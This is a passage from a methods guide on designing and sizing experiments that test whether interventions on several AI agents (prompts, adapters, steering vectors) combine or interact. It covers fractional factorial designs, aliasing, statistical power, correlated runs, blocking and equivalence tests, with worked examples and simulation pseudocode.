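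The analysis has to account for how agents are grouped. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two groups of five agents have three treated members each, two have one each, and a fifth group has none. To test for spillover between the 60% and 20% shares, they compare the untreated members of the two 60% groups with those of the two 20% groups. If the share doesn't affect untreated members, swapping the "60%" and "20%" labels between whole groups wouldn't change those members' outcomes. They can therefore recalculate the comparison for every way of giving two of the four groups the 60% label and see how extreme the real result is. There are only six ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/6, however many agents each group has. With four groups at each share, there are 70 ways, and the minimum is 1/70.

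This method assumes that groups don't affect one another, which fresh runs ensure. It also assumes that an agent's outcome depends only on its own treatment and the number of treated members in its group. The second assumption is doubtful when a group has a leader or specialised roles, because treating the leader may have a larger effect than treating any other member. In such groups, the tester should randomise the share of agents treated within each role.

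## Testing a chosen fraction of the combinations

Each added intervention doubles the number of cells, because a tester who adds a sixth has to run each of the 32 existing combinations with and without it. Eight interventions need 256 cells. A tester can calculate 256 quantities from those cells, and 219 of them are interactions among three or more agents. The rest are 28 pairwise interactions, 8 main effects and an overall average. A fractional factorial design runs only some of the cells, so the tester can't separate some effects from others. The choice of cells determines which ones.

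### Five agents in 16 cells

Suppose the software team gets two more agents, one that writes test cases and one that merges the finished code. A is still the planner's prompt, B the coder's adapter and C the reviewer's steering vector. D is a prompt for the test writer, and E is an adapter for the merging agent. To choose half of the 32 cells, the tester writes down the 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, multiplies the four signs in each row and uses the product as the sign of E.

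| A | B | C | D | E = ABCD | Interventions on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | + | E |
| + | − | − | − | − | A |
| − | + | − | − | − | B |
| + | + | − | − | + | A, B, E |
| − | − | + | − | − | C |
| + | − | + | − | + | A, C, E |
| − | + | + | − | + | B, C, E |
| + | + | + | − | − | A, B, C |
| − | − | − | + | − | D |
| + | − | − | + | + | A, D, E |
| − | + | − | + | + | B, D, E |
| + | + | − | + | − | A, B, D |
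| − | − | + | + | + | C, D, E |
| + | − | + | + | − | A, C, D |
| − | + | + | + | − | B, C, D |
| + | + | + | + | + | All five |

This half contains the five groups with one treated agent, the ten with three, and the one with all five. It doesn't include the untreated group.

Statisticians call the rule E = ABCD the generator of the design. Any column multiplied by itself gives a column of pluses, written I, so multiplying both sides of the rule by E gives

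I = ABCDE

Multiplying both sides of this by AB cancels the A and the B on the right and leaves AB = CDE. In every row of the table, the signs of A and B have the same product as the signs of C, D and E. The two effects therefore share one column, and the number that the tester calculates from it is their sum. This is aliasing. Each of the ten pairs shares its column with the triple made up of the other three agents:

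AB = CDE, AC = BDE, AD = BCE, AE = BCD, BC = ADE,
BD = ACE, BE = ACD, CD = ABE, CE = ABD, DE = ABC

Each main effect shares a column with the interaction of the other four agents, such as A = BCDE.

Repeating the same 16 cells doesn't separate these effects. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used this design to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model, and ran every cell with two random seeds. The contrast for one pair, a new training algorithm and a new kind of layer, was +0.011 with the first seed and +0.014 with the second, on a scale where lower is better. The second seed makes noise an unlikely explanation, but the contrast could still come from either the interaction of that pair or the three-way interaction of the other changes.

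### Resolution

With four agents, testing half of the combinations takes eight cells. The generator D = ABC gives I = ABCD, so each pair's interaction shares a column with another pair's (AB = CD, AC = BD and AD = BC). If the interaction between the planner's and the coder's interventions is +5 points and the one between the reviewer's and the test writer's is −5, they cancel and their shared column shows zero.

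*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes an experiment that used this design to test four aids for a coding agent that prepares input files for scientific simulations: a search tool, a cheat sheet, a file check that the agent can call and a compulsory check at the end. The researchers decided against adding one aid at a time because that would miss a case where the search tool and the final check help only together. But the eight combinations they tested can't separate the interaction between those two aids from the interaction between the other two. The contrast that combines both interactions, calculated from the published scores, is −0.010, which is about the same size as three of the four main effects. It is barely larger than its standard error, so there may be no interaction to explain.

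The resolution of a design is the number of letters in the shortest combination that equals I, written as a Roman numeral. The design with I = ABCD has resolution IV and the one with I = ABCDE has resolution V. *The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) gives the rule that a design of resolution R never mixes an effect of p factors with an effect of fewer than R − p factors.

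| Resolution | Effects that share a column | What a tester can conclude about composition |
|---|---|---|
| **III** | Main effects with pairs | Nothing about interactions, and nothing certain about main effects unless the pairs are small |
| **IV** | Pairs with other pairs | Which interventions help on average (if triples are small), and that some pair in a set interacts, but not which one |
| **V** | Pairs with triples | Which pair interacts, if triples are small |

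The earlier example with three roles shows how a resolution III design can mislead. The half of its eight cells with C = AB contains the three teams with one intervention and the team with all three. Their violation rates were 36%, 40%, 20% and 14%. From these four cells, the adapter's main effect is (40 + 14 − 36 − 20)/2 = −1 point, while all eight cells gave −4.5. The 3.5-point difference is the interaction between the planner's prompt and the reviewer's vector, which shares the adapter's column in this half and has the opposite sign. A developer who saw only these four cells would probably drop the adapter.

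The next table gives the smallest standard designs in *Latin square and related designs*, part of a statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency.

| Interventions | All cells | At least resolution IV | At least resolution V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 6 | 64 | 16 | 32 |
| 7 | 128 | 16 | 64 |
| 8 | 256 | 16 | 64 |

Eight interventions have 37 effects of interest (the average, 8 main effects and 28 pairs), so 32 cells can't separate them all. The handbook mentions a less regular design with 48 cells as an alternative to 64. It also gives a 32-cell design in which 13 of the 28 pairs share no column with another pair. These 13 are all the pairs that include at least one of two particular factors, so a tester who mainly suspects the planner and the reviewer can assign those agents' interventions to the two factors.

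### Are high-order interactions small?

A tester who takes the AB column as the effect of AB assumes that CDE is small. Fractions generally depend on two such assumptions, that only a few effects matter (often called sparsity) and that interactions among three or more factors are small. Box and Hunter argue that the second is reasonable in industrial experiments because outcomes usually change smoothly with a quantity such as temperature, and two versions of an ingredient usually behave somewhat alike. They still recommend holding the assumption tentatively and checking it as results arrive. Their reasons are weaker for a group of agents, where an intervention is either on or off and a single vote can switch the outcome.

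Evidence from language models gives partial support. *More Is Not Always Better* tests all 32 combinations of five components of a single agent. On a question-answering benchmark, main effects explained 91.6% of the variation between combinations. Adding all ten pairwise interactions raised this only to 93.7% and made predictions for left-out combinations worse. But most of that variation comes from one component, tool use. Among agents with tools, structured reasoning lowered the average score from 0.233 to 0.215, and self-reflection lowered it to 0.193. If these effects simply added, agents with both would score 0.175, but they scored 0.220. The gap of 0.045 is only about twice its standard error, but it is larger than either separate effect. A main-effects model can therefore explain about nine-tenths of the variation and still leave out an interaction that would change a developer's choice.

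In Sengupta's experiment, the largest pairwise contrast was an eighth of the largest main effect, which fits the second assumption. The first assumption failed, because ten of the 15 contrasts were clearly larger than noise, including six of the pairwise contrasts. A standard method that estimates noise by assuming most effects are zero gave a figure almost six times too high. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering, and found that a single pair accounted for 19% of the variation that other effects left unexplained.

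All three experiments combined parts of one model or one system. Groups of agents can break both assumptions completely.

### When one untreated agent is enough to cause harm

Suppose each of five agents knows a password, and any untreated agent will give it away. Harm stops only when all five agents are treated. Let y be 1 if harm stops and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be 1 for a treated agent and −1 for an untreated one. Then (1 + x)/2 is 1 for a treated agent and 0 for an untreated one, so

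y = (1 + x_A)/2 × (1 + x_B)/2 × (1 + x_C)/2 × (1 + x_D)/2 × (1 + x_E)/2

Multiplying this out gives 32 terms, one for the average and one for each main effect and interaction. Each has the coefficient 1/32, so the five-way interaction is as large as any main effect. A coefficient is half the contrast defined earlier, and for a pair it is a quarter of the difference in differences.

In the half fraction with I = ABCDE, the AB column gives the sum of the AB and CDE effects, which is 1/32 + 1/32 = 1/16. As a difference in differences, that is 25 points, twice the true average of 12.5. All the other columns also give twice the correct value.

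The tester can't detect the problem from the 16 cells, because a model with only main effects and pairwise interactions fits all of them exactly. Among the cells that the tester didn't run, the same model predicts that harm stops 37.5% of the time both in the untreated group and with any four agents treated. The true figure is zero in both cases. The other half of the design, with E = −ABCD, omits the fully treated group, so harm continues in all 16 cells and every intervention looks useless.

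Votes and vetoes cause similar errors. In the second row of this table, harm stops when at least three of the five agents are treated. In the third row, a single treated agent can veto the harmful action.

| Harm stops when | True coefficient of each pair | Half fraction gives |
|---|---|---|
| All five are treated | 1/32 | 1/16 |
| At least three are treated | 0 | −1/16 |
| At least one is treated | −1/32 | 0 |

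With a majority vote, treating a second agent adds to the effect of the first when one of the others is treated, and is redundant when two are. These cases cancel over all settings, but the half fraction still gives ten negative interactions. With a veto, every cell in the half fraction has at least one treated agent, so harm stops in all of them and the tester sees no effects. Groups that tip from one stable state to another, such as those De Marzo and colleagues studied, also have a threshold. Real agents don't follow their treatment perfectly, so the distortions are smaller than in the table. But a tester who knows that the group votes, or that one agent can block the rest, has good reason to expect large high-order interactions.

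### Adding cells to a fraction

Any fraction the tester chooses should include both the untreated and fully treated groups. For five agents, this means adding the untreated group to the half fraction as a 17th cell. The half fraction already includes the five groups with one treated agent, so the tester can then calculate the additive forecast for the fully treated group and compare it with the actual result, without assuming anything about high-order interactions. In the password example, the forecast would be that treating every agent never stops the harm, when in fact it always does.

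Running a few more cells can separate a pair's interaction from its alias. If the AB column shows a large effect, the tester can add the group in which only the planner and the coder are treated. That group, the untreated group and the two groups where only one of those agents is treated form a 2 × 2 experiment on the pair, with the other three interventions off. The difference in differences doesn't include CDE, but it depends on only these four cells, so each needs more runs than it had in the fraction.

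In the experiment on simulation files, the researchers added a cell for the cheat sheet with both file checks, because they expected it to be the best combination and the fraction didn't include it. It scored 0.911 on the tasks used for choosing components, while a combination they had already run scored 0.921.

When several aliases are in doubt, the tester can run a second fraction with some signs reversed. Reversing every sign is called a fold-over. *Powerful Foldover Designs* (Stallrich, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the fold-over's well-known guarantee that main effects no longer share columns with pair interactions. Box and Hunter show why this matters with the example of a chemical plant that filtered its product too slowly. Engineers tested seven possible causes in eight cells. Three changes seemed to shorten filtering: well water (by 10.9 minutes), a higher temperature (by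 16.6 minutes) and slower addition of caustic soda (by 22.8 minutes).

The engineers then ran the eight opposite cells. With both sets combined, the estimated effect of temperature fell to 0.4 minutes, so the plant would have paid to heat the product for almost no benefit if it had relied on the first set alone. An effect of 16.2 minutes also appeared in a column shared by three pairs of factors, of which the most likely source was water and caustic soda. Well water lengthened filtering by 9.5 minutes when workers added the soda fast and shortened it by 22.8 minutes when they added it slowly. Further runs that changed only to well water and slow addition took about 40 minutes, which solved the problem.

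A full fold-over doesn't help a design with I = ABCD, because reversing all four signs leaves their product unchanged and the tester would run the same eight cells again. Reversing only one factor's signs gives the other eight cells. Box and Hunter show that, in general, reversing a single factor separates its main effect and all its pair interactions from the other main effects and pair interactions. This suits a tester who suspects one agent. pyDOE's *Improving Fractional Factorial Design Resolution*, a guide to design software, also distinguishes mirror-image fold-overs from ones that break up specific aliases.

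### From screening to a full factorial

With many interventions, the tester can first run a small fraction of the combinations to find the interventions that matter, and then run every combination of those. The first experiment may already include some of the runs needed for the second. For example, the half fraction for five agents includes all 16 combinations of any four interventions. If the merging agent's adapter turns out to have no effect, alone or combined with others, the tester already has a full factorial on the other four interventions.

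This approach can discard an intervention that matters if the tester looks only at main effects. One of Sengupta's changes, a gate on the model's attention layers, had a main effect within the noise (+0.002). But it was part of three of the six pairwise contrasts that exceeded the noise, including one of +0.012 with the new training algorithm. Since a main effect can also hide a reversal, the tester should keep an intervention if either its main effect or any column containing one of its pairs is large. This isn't possible at resolution III, because pairs have no columns of their own.

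### Deciding each treatment by chance

A tester can also choose the combinations at random. In a probabilistic factorial design, each unit receives each treatment independently with a set probability, which Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025) call the dosage in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*. They developed the theory for experiments on biological cells and assume that units don't interfere with each other. Agents in a team can affect each other, so the unit has to be a whole run. Before each run, the tester decides at random, separately for each agent, whether to switch on that agent's intervention, using the dosage as the probability.

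Shyamal and colleagues prove that assigning every treatment with probability one half is close to the best choice. The expected error in the estimated coefficients is at most 1 + O(ln n / n) times the lowest error that any set of probabilities could achieve with n units, so the disadvantage disappears as n grows. This holds for a model with any maximum order of interaction, as long as no higher-order interactions exist. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n once n is large enough, but the proof doesn't give a practical number for how large n must be.

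The proof doesn't cover models that omit real interactions. Shyamal and colleagues simulated this case with five treatments, and one half still appeared to be the best probability. Random assignment has an advantage here over a fixed half fraction. With five agents and 320 runs, each of the 32 cells gets about ten runs, so the columns for AB and CDE are no longer identical. An omitted interaction then mostly adds noise to the AB estimate, and the noise shrinks with more runs. In the password example, the estimate would approach 1/32 instead of staying at 1/16.

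The disadvantage of random assignment is that it covers the combinations unevenly. In a simulation with eight treatments, 64 units and no interactions, the average squared error was 0.16 with random assignment and 0.14 with a resolution V fraction. Random assignment can also miss important combinations. With ten agents and 400 runs, the fully treated group has a 68% chance of never appearing, so the tester should set aside runs for it and for the untreated group. For tests run in several rounds, Shyamal and colleagues give a way to adjust the probabilities after each round to make up for combinations that have been rare so far. In their simulations, this helped most when each round was small.

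### Model calls and set-up work

A fraction has fewer cells, but it may not need fewer runs. Box and Hunter show that the variance of any estimated contrast is

4σ² / N

where σ² is the variance of a single run and N is the total number of runs. The number of cells isn't in the formula. If a tester needs 320 runs to measure an interaction precisely enough, 20 runs in each of 16 cells and 10 runs in each of 32 cells give the same precision. The fraction saves no model calls in that case, and it leaves pairs mixed with triples.

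Testing only a fraction of the combinations does save set-up work, which can be a good reason to do it. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026) describes ENACT, an experiment on six changes to the feedback that health staff receive from national audits. The researchers used 32 of the 64 combinations for logistical reasons. They set the sample size separately, based on the smallest effect they wanted to detect, and randomised 638 people. For agents, switching a prompt, an adapter or a steering vector on or off usually takes one line in a settings file, so setting up 32 combinations is hardly more work than setting up 16. Set-up work matters more when each combination needs its own training, as it would if the developer trained the agents' adapters together.

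A tester with enough runs to repeat a half fraction can usually run the other half instead. The manual for one design program, Stat-Ease's *Randomized Factorial Designs*, advises against replicating fractional designs. Sengupta's 32 runs could have covered all 32 combinations once, which would have estimated each contrast just as precisely and separated the effects of pairs from those of triples. Repeating the half fraction did give Sengupta a direct measure of the noise between runs, which one run per combination doesn't provide. Tests on agents rarely require this choice, because estimating a violation rate takes so many runs that the full factorial for five interventions will have several per combination anyway.

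A fraction saves model calls when the full factorial has more cells than the number of runs the tester needs for precision. This happens when each run is long and expensive but gives a precise result, as in Sengupta's training runs, or when there are many interventions. Suppose 128 runs are enough for a team with eight interventions, where the full factorial would take at least 256. The tester could run the 64-cell design twice, but the 128-cell half fraction takes the same number of runs and mixes pairwise interactions only with six-way interactions.

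## How many runs an interaction test needs

Identical teams given identical tasks get different results, so a tester has to average over many runs to see the effect of one intervention, and over many more to see whether two interventions interact. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents on the same 500 programming tasks ten times in each of twelve configurations. Within a configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Even then, tiny numerical differences in how the hardware runs the model can change a token, after which two attempts at the same task take different routes.

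Runs of the same group can also diverge when a small early difference changes which steps follow. In the pipeline studied in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (2026), small differences between first-round scores determine whether there is a second round. The standard deviation between runs in that study was roughly 40% to 90% of the average, and with five runs per statement, none of the effects reached significance. In the software team, the reviewer's decision to accept or reject a draft likewise determines whether there is another round.

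### Twice the standard error

Let s be the standard deviation of the outcome between runs in the same cell, and suppose the tester splits N runs equally over the four cells of a 2 × 2 experiment. The main effect of an intervention is the average of the N/2 runs that have it minus the average of the N/2 runs that don't. Each average has a variance of 2s²/N, and the variance of a difference between independent averages is the sum of their variances, so

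standard error of a main effect = √(2s²/N + 2s²/N) = 2s/√N

The difference in differences combines four averages of only N/4 runs each, and each of these has a variance of 4s²/N:

standard error of the interaction = √(4 × 4s²/N) = 4s/√N

An interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main effect estimate. Halving a standard error takes four times as many runs, so an interaction as large as the main effect needs four times the runs. Most interactions are probably smaller. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, suggests assuming by default that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. For example, a treatment with an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in another has a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10. The interaction then needs 4² = 16 times the runs, because it is half the size and has twice the standard error.

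To get actual numbers, the tester chooses a significance level and the power, which is the probability of a significant result if the effect is real. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the true effect has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. A main effect of 0.5s therefore needs

N = (2.80 × 2 / 0.5)² ≈ 126 runs

and an interaction of 0.25s needs

N = (2.80 × 4 / 0.25)² ≈ 2,010 runs

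A tester who plans for the main effect and stops at 126 runs has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Gelman points out that in such a small experiment, an estimate reaches significance only if it is far too large. Significant estimates are on average more than three times the true interaction.

Experiments on groups of agents have mostly been much smaller than 2,010 runs. Fukui's first study had 15 runs per cell. With four cells of that size, an experiment has 80% power only for interactions of at least 1.45s, almost three times the main effect in the calculation above. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) calculates runs per cell for a different purpose, to make the cell averages reliable enough to tell configurations apart. Four runs per cell meet its threshold if half the variance in single-run scores comes from real differences between cells, but in a 2 × 2 experiment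 they leave the interaction with a standard error of s.

Adding a third intervention doesn't make the pairwise interactions harder to estimate if the tester averages each one over both settings of the third. All N runs then contribute, and the standard error is still 4s/√N. Estimating a pairwise interaction with the third intervention off uses only half the runs, so it takes twice as many in total to reach the same standard error. The three-way interaction has a standard error of 8s/√N, and detecting one of 0.25s takes about 8,040 runs.

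### Weakened, cancelled and reversed effects

The factor of 16 depends on how much one intervention changes the effect of the other. Suppose the reviewer's steering vector improves the outcome by 0.5s when the coder has no adapter. The table shows what happens if the adapter halves, cancels or reverses this effect.

| Effect of steering with the adapter | Interaction | Runs to detect it | Main effect | Runs to detect it |
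|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.25s (halved)** | 0.25s | 2,010 | 0.375s | 224 |
| **0 (cancelled)** | 0.5s | 503 | 0.25s | 503 |
| **−0.5s (reversed)** | 1.0s | 126 | 0 | No number is enough |

If the adapter and the vector are equally effective alone, cancellation means that using both works no better than using one, and reversal means that using both has no effect. *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments* simulated clinical trials over this whole range and up to drugs that strongly reinforce each other.

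An experiment with about a hundred runs can therefore detect a complete reversal but will usually miss a weakened effect. That may be enough for a developer worried mainly about interventions that become harmful in combination, but a partial reversal is harder to detect. If steering improves the outcome by 0.5s without the adapter and worsens it by 0.1s with the adapter, detecting the interaction takes about 350 runs, and showing that the effect changed sign takes many more.

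Developers often test an interaction after a successful test of one intervention, and they may reuse the first test's sample size, which can leave the second underpowered. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates the follow-up's power when the first test has two cells and 80% power. If a second factor cancels the effect, a four-cell follow-up with the same number of observations per cell has only 51% power. If the second factor removes 70% of the effect, the follow-up needs four times as many observations per cell to reach 80% power, so a first test with 100 observations in total requires a follow-up with 800.

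### The halved contrast

The contrasts calculated earlier for the three roles halve the difference in differences, a textbook convention. According to *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, the statistician Frank Yates introduced it in the 1930s, partly for convenience. Under this convention, the effect of A is the main effect plus the interaction when B is on, and the main effect minus the interaction when B is off.

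Halving the contrast halves both its standard error and the effect to be detected, so the test needs the same number of runs. The standard error falls to 2s/√N, the same as for a main effect, but an interaction of 0.25s becomes a contrast of 0.125s, and detecting it still takes 2,010 runs.

The convention can easily mislead readers of sample-size statements. *Optimizing Self-Monitoring in a Digital Weight Loss Intervention (Spark)*, the protocol of a trial with three factors, states that 172 participants are enough to detect either a main effect or an interaction of 0.53 standard deviations, or 2.4 kg, after allowing for 35% to drop out. The same sample size is enough for both only if the interaction is defined as half the difference in differences, so the trial could reliably detect a difference in differences of 4.8 kg. Its power to detect one of 2.4 kg would be about 29%.

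In 1935 Jerzy Neyman called interactions between two factors "practically undetectable" in experiments of the usual size and warned that missing them could lead to bad recommendations. Yates replied that only factorial experiments can assess interactions at all, and that researchers identify them over a series of experiments. Neyman's point about sample size still holds, but a series of experiments is much more practical with agents than with crops, because researchers can run the next experiment without waiting a year for another harvest.

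### What counts as an observation

One run of the software team can produce dozens of messages and separate scores for three agents, so a tester who counts each of these as an observation can seem to have thousands. Zheng and colleagues show the problem with this in their budget experiment. Discussion among eight identical agents increased the change in questionnaire answers by about 0.9 units in both scenarios, but about three-quarters of that increase also occurred when agents wrote only to themselves.

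Zheng and colleagues compared eight runs with discussion to five without, using one average per run. In the first scenario, all eight averages with discussion were higher than all five without. There are 1,287 ways to choose which eight of the 13 runs get the label "discussion", and only the actual choice gives such a large difference, so the exact p-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In the second scenario, the p-value was 0.0039.

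They also compared discussion with a condition that had neither briefings nor discussion, using a version of the system without its usual method of extracting memories. Each condition had three runs. In the first scenario, the p-value was 0.00000006 when they counted the 24 agents on each side as separate observations, and 0.10 when they counted runs. Six runs can be divided into two labelled groups of three in only 20 ways, and a two-sided test also counts the mirror image of the most extreme division, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20. Three runs per condition therefore can't give a significant two-sided result in this test, however large the effect is. A significant result is possible with four runs per condition, where the lowest possible p-value is 2/70, or 0.029.

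Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents that interact are no longer independent replicates. The advice to count runs is right, but the drift isn't direct evidence for it, because discussion could change agents without making those in the same run more alike than those in different runs. The intraclass correlation, r, measures this likeness directly, as the share of the variance between agents that comes from differences between runs. In the main experiment it was between −0.08 and 0.13, and the highest value came from agents that had never talked to each other. These estimates are rough because each comes from five to eight runs, but they give little sign that discussion made the questionnaire answers more alike.

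Agents can become far more alike on the subject they discuss. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, had groups of 25 agents discuss contested questions such as immigration for ten rounds. In 53 of 108 runs, every agent that still held a position ended on the same side, and in 21 of those, all 25 agents took the same extreme position. If half of the runs ended with everyone in favour and half with everyone against, r would be 1, and asking all 25 agents in a run would tell a tester no more than asking one.

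### The design effect

When each run contributes m agents, the variance of an average over all the agents is larger than it would be for independent agents by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Dividing the number of agent records by the design effect gives the number of independent records that would carry the same information. For 1,000 records from 100 runs with ten agents each:

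| Correlation within a run, r | Design effect | Equivalent independent records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 690 |
| 0.13 | 2.17 | 461 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |

Even a correlation of r = 0.05, which few testers would notice, removes almost a third of the information. Adding agents to a run doesn't make up for this, because a run never provides more information than 1/r independent records, which is two records at r = 0.5. A tester with a fixed budget therefore learns more from additional runs than from additional agents in each run, unless the developer plans to use larger groups.

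The tester can usually avoid estimating r by reducing each run to one number before the analysis. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) describes a simulated technology forum that researchers ran 30 times with different random seeds, each time for 30 simulated days. They calculated the confidence intervals from the 30 runs rather than from individual posts.

Correlation between agents in the same run makes comparisons within that run more precise. Suppose each run has ten interchangeable coders and the tester treats five of them, chosen at random. Anything that makes all ten do better or worse, such as an easy task, cancels when the tester subtracts the untreated average from the treated one. The variance of this difference is 1 − r times its value for independent agents, so at r = 0.5 the 1,000 records give the same precision as 2,000 records from independent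 agents. The tester should still calculate one difference per run and analyse those differences, because the effect of treatment may vary between runs.

An interaction test can use the same method. If the tester treats half the coders in every run and steers the reviewer in half of the runs, the interaction is how much steering the reviewer changes the difference between treated and untreated coders in the same run. This works only for outcomes measured separately for each agent, such as security holes in each coder's part of the program, and not for the security of the finished program, which is a single outcome for the whole run. The within-run difference also leaves out any benefit that treated coders pass on to untreated ones, so it can be small even when the intervention helps the group a great deal.

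### Shared tasks and seeds

Tasks vary in difficulty, and if every cell gets different tasks, this variation becomes part of s. The tester can remove it by treating each task as a block and running it once in each of the four cells. Each task then gives its own difference in differences, and the task's difficulty cancels out. The standard error of the mean difference in differences is the standard deviation of these values divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of ρ between cells, blocking multiplies the number of runs needed by 1 − ρ.

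The saving could be large. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 99 programming problems to 16 models five times each. A model usually solved a problem on all five attempts or on none, and the median correlation between attempts at the same problem was 0.744. If runs in different cells were that strongly correlated, the test would need about 515 runs instead of 2,010. The real saving will probably be smaller, because the interventions change which tasks a team fails, and a team that revises its work over several rounds may be less consistent than one model answering once.

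The same correlation is a problem when a tester reuses a few tasks many times and treats the runs as independent. Zhou and colleagues found that pooling 495 attempts at 99 problems gave confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for predicting performance on new problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model. They calculate that repeats become worthwhile once a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 attempts at an existing one. In an interaction test, the relevant variation is in the interaction itself from task to task, and a tester can separate that from noise only by running at least some tasks twice in every cell.

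Runs in the same block can also share a random seed or some early text. Fadel and colleagues generated the first round of each discussion once and used it for both the group and a control in which the same agents worked alone. The groups ended with less variety of opinion than the controls in 98 of 108 comparisons. In the software team, cells that differ only in the coder's and reviewer's interventions can share a plan, but cells that differ in the planner's prompt can't, because the prompt affects the plan.

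Fadel and colleagues used only three seeds, and each seed fixed the agents' starting opinions for every model and topic. They warn that their 36 combinations of model, topic and seed aren't independent replications and that their intervals are probably too narrow. Having very few blocks also limits how low the p-value can go. One simple test flips the signs of the blocks' differences in differences in every possible way, and its lowest two-sided p-value with T blocks is 2/2^T. That minimum is 0.0625 with five blocks and 0.031 with six.

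### Rates near 0% or 100%

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the standard deviation between runs is

s = √(p(1 − p))

The value of s is 0.5 at a violation rate of 50%, 0.3 at 10% and 0.1 at 1%. This decrease doesn't make interactions easier to detect for rare violations, because the interaction in percentage points shrinks faster than s does.

| Rates with neither, A, B and both | Interaction | Runs for 80% power |
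|---|---|---|
| 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% | +10 points | 2,040 |
| 4%, 2%, 2%, 1% | +1 point | 27,500 |

In both rows each intervention halves the risk, but the second row takes 13 times as many runs. Switching to log-odds doesn't help. On that scale, a cell with n runs adds 1/(np(1 − p)) to the variance, which grows as p approaches 0 or 1. At a true rate of 1%, 100 runs have a 37% chance of containing no violations, which leaves the observed log-odds undefined. The tester may already have chosen harder tasks to leave room for a joint effect, and these also save runs. A finer outcome, such as the number of holes in each program instead of whether it has any, can save runs too.

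The rates in the earlier example with three roles ranged from 14% to 48%, so none were close to 0% or 100%. The average difference in differences for the planner's prompt and the reviewer's vector was 7 points. If those were the true rates and the tester spread 800 runs evenly over the eight teams, the estimate of that average would have a standard error of 6.1 points, and the test would have about 21% power. Reaching 80% power would take about 4,800 runs, or 600 per team.

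Testing several pairs requires more runs because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% level equally among three pairs raises the number of runs by about a third, and among ten pairs by about 70%. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) finds a similar increase in simulations based on a study of racial discrimination. Detecting two main effects and an interaction with at least 80% power took 720 observations when each test had its own 5% error rate and 1,056 when the three tests shared a single 5% rate.

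### Simulating the experiment first

The formulas assume equal variances in all cells and roughly normal averages. When rates are low, tasks differ or the design is unusual, it is safer to simulate the experiment. *On Calculating Power for Interactions in 2 x 2 Factorial Designs* describes the basic recipe: write down the four averages expected, generate data from them, test the interaction, repeat many times and count how often the result is significant. For a yes-or-no outcome with tasks as blocks, it looks like this:

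```
rate = {none: 0.40, A: 0.20, B: 0.20, both: 0.10}
T = 510              # tasks, each run once in all four cells
spread = 0           # how much tasks differ in difficulty
margin = 0.10        # used only for the equivalence test

repeat 10,000 times:
    for each task t from 1 to T:
        u = random normal value with mean 0 and s.d. spread
        for each cell c:
            chance = inverse_logit(logit(rate[c]) + u)
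            y[c] = 1 with probability chance, otherwise 0
        d[t] = y[both] - y[A] - y[B] + y[none]
    estimate = mean(d)
    se = sd(d) / sqrt(T)
    if |estimate| > 1.96 * se: add 1 to detected
    if |estimate| + 1.645 * se < margin: add 1 to equivalent

power to detect the interaction = detected / 10,000
power to show equivalence = equivalent / 10,000
```

To check the program against the formula, the tester first sets the spread to zero and simulates 510 tasks in each of four cells (2,040 runs), which should give a power of about 80%. The tester can then set the spread from a pilot. Increasing the spread pulls the average rates towards 50%, so the four starting rates need adjusting until the simulated averages match the expected ones. Next, the tester changes the rates so that the true interaction is zero. The program should then find a significant interaction about 5% of the time.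 If it finds one much more often, the planned test isn't valid for that design.

Ten pilot runs estimate s with an error of roughly a quarter in either direction. The number of runs needed depends on s², so it is uncertain by about half. It is sensible to repeat the simulation with a larger s and check whether the budget still covers enough runs.

### When the interaction isn't significant

Finding no significant interaction in the 800-run experiment above would be very weak evidence that the interventions compose. A real interaction of 7 points would go undetected about four times out of five, and the 95% interval would extend about 12 points either side of the estimate.

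A similar mistake is to test one intervention separately with and without the other, then compare which results are significant. Suppose steering lowers violations by 10 points without the adapter and by 6 points with it, each with a standard error of 4. The first effect is significant (p = 0.01) and the second isn't (p = 0.13), but the difference between them is 4 points with a standard error of 5.7 (p = 0.48), which doesn't show interference. Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

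Clinical researchers have often assumed no interaction, or tested for one and ignored it if it wasn't significant. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* describes work by Brennan Kahan showing that this two-step procedure gives biased estimates of the treatment effects even when there is no interaction. *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials* recommends that researchers state whether they assumed an interaction when calculating the sample size, and that they report the estimated interaction with its precision whatever the result.

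### Showing that an interaction is small

To support the claim that effects add within a margin, the tester needs an equivalence test. It starts from the opposite assumption, that the interaction is at least as large as the margin m in one direction or the other, and asks whether the data rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level:

(estimate + m) / standard error > 1.645, which rules out an interaction of −m or below

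(m − estimate) / standard error > 1.645, which rules out an interaction of m or above

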